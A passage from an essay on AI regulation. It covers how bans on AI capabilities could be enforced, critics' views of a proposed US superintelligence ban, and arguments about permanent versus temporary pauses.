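How much of this advantage remains depends on what the law forbids. An inspector can download a nudifier app, try it on a test picture and have the evidence in minutes, without the developer's help. Testing whether an unreleased model can automate AI research takes experts, a lot of computing power and access to the company's laboratory. A ban on models with that ability would need many of the same tests as an approval system, and the developer would still hold most of the evidence.

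Critics of the American bill worry about what society would lose. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF 2026), a Washington think tank, called banning advances in AI "a profound mistake" and listed faster medical breakthroughs, better science, higher productivity and lower costs for families as benefits. Casar also hopes for medical breakthroughs, and says that the bill would not pause all AI. So they disagree partly about whether these benefits require systems with the forbidden traits. Society would lose much less than ITIF suggests if specialised medical AI can provide most of them, but the loss could be enormous if a cure depends on an AI that can run a research programme by itself.

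Some critics share the sponsors' fears. The AI researcher Marcus (2026), in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, supports a new AI agency and thinks a temporary pause, perhaps lasting years, may be necessary. He opposes a permanent, unilateral US ban. Acemoglu and Lensman's model gives some support to his objection to permanence, because in the model a permanent ban keeps holding back a technology after the evidence suggests it is probably safe. But the damage in their model is lost output. If the danger is extinction, a few decades without a disaster may not be reassuring enough, and requiring a future Congress to repeal the ban is one way to demand stronger evidence.
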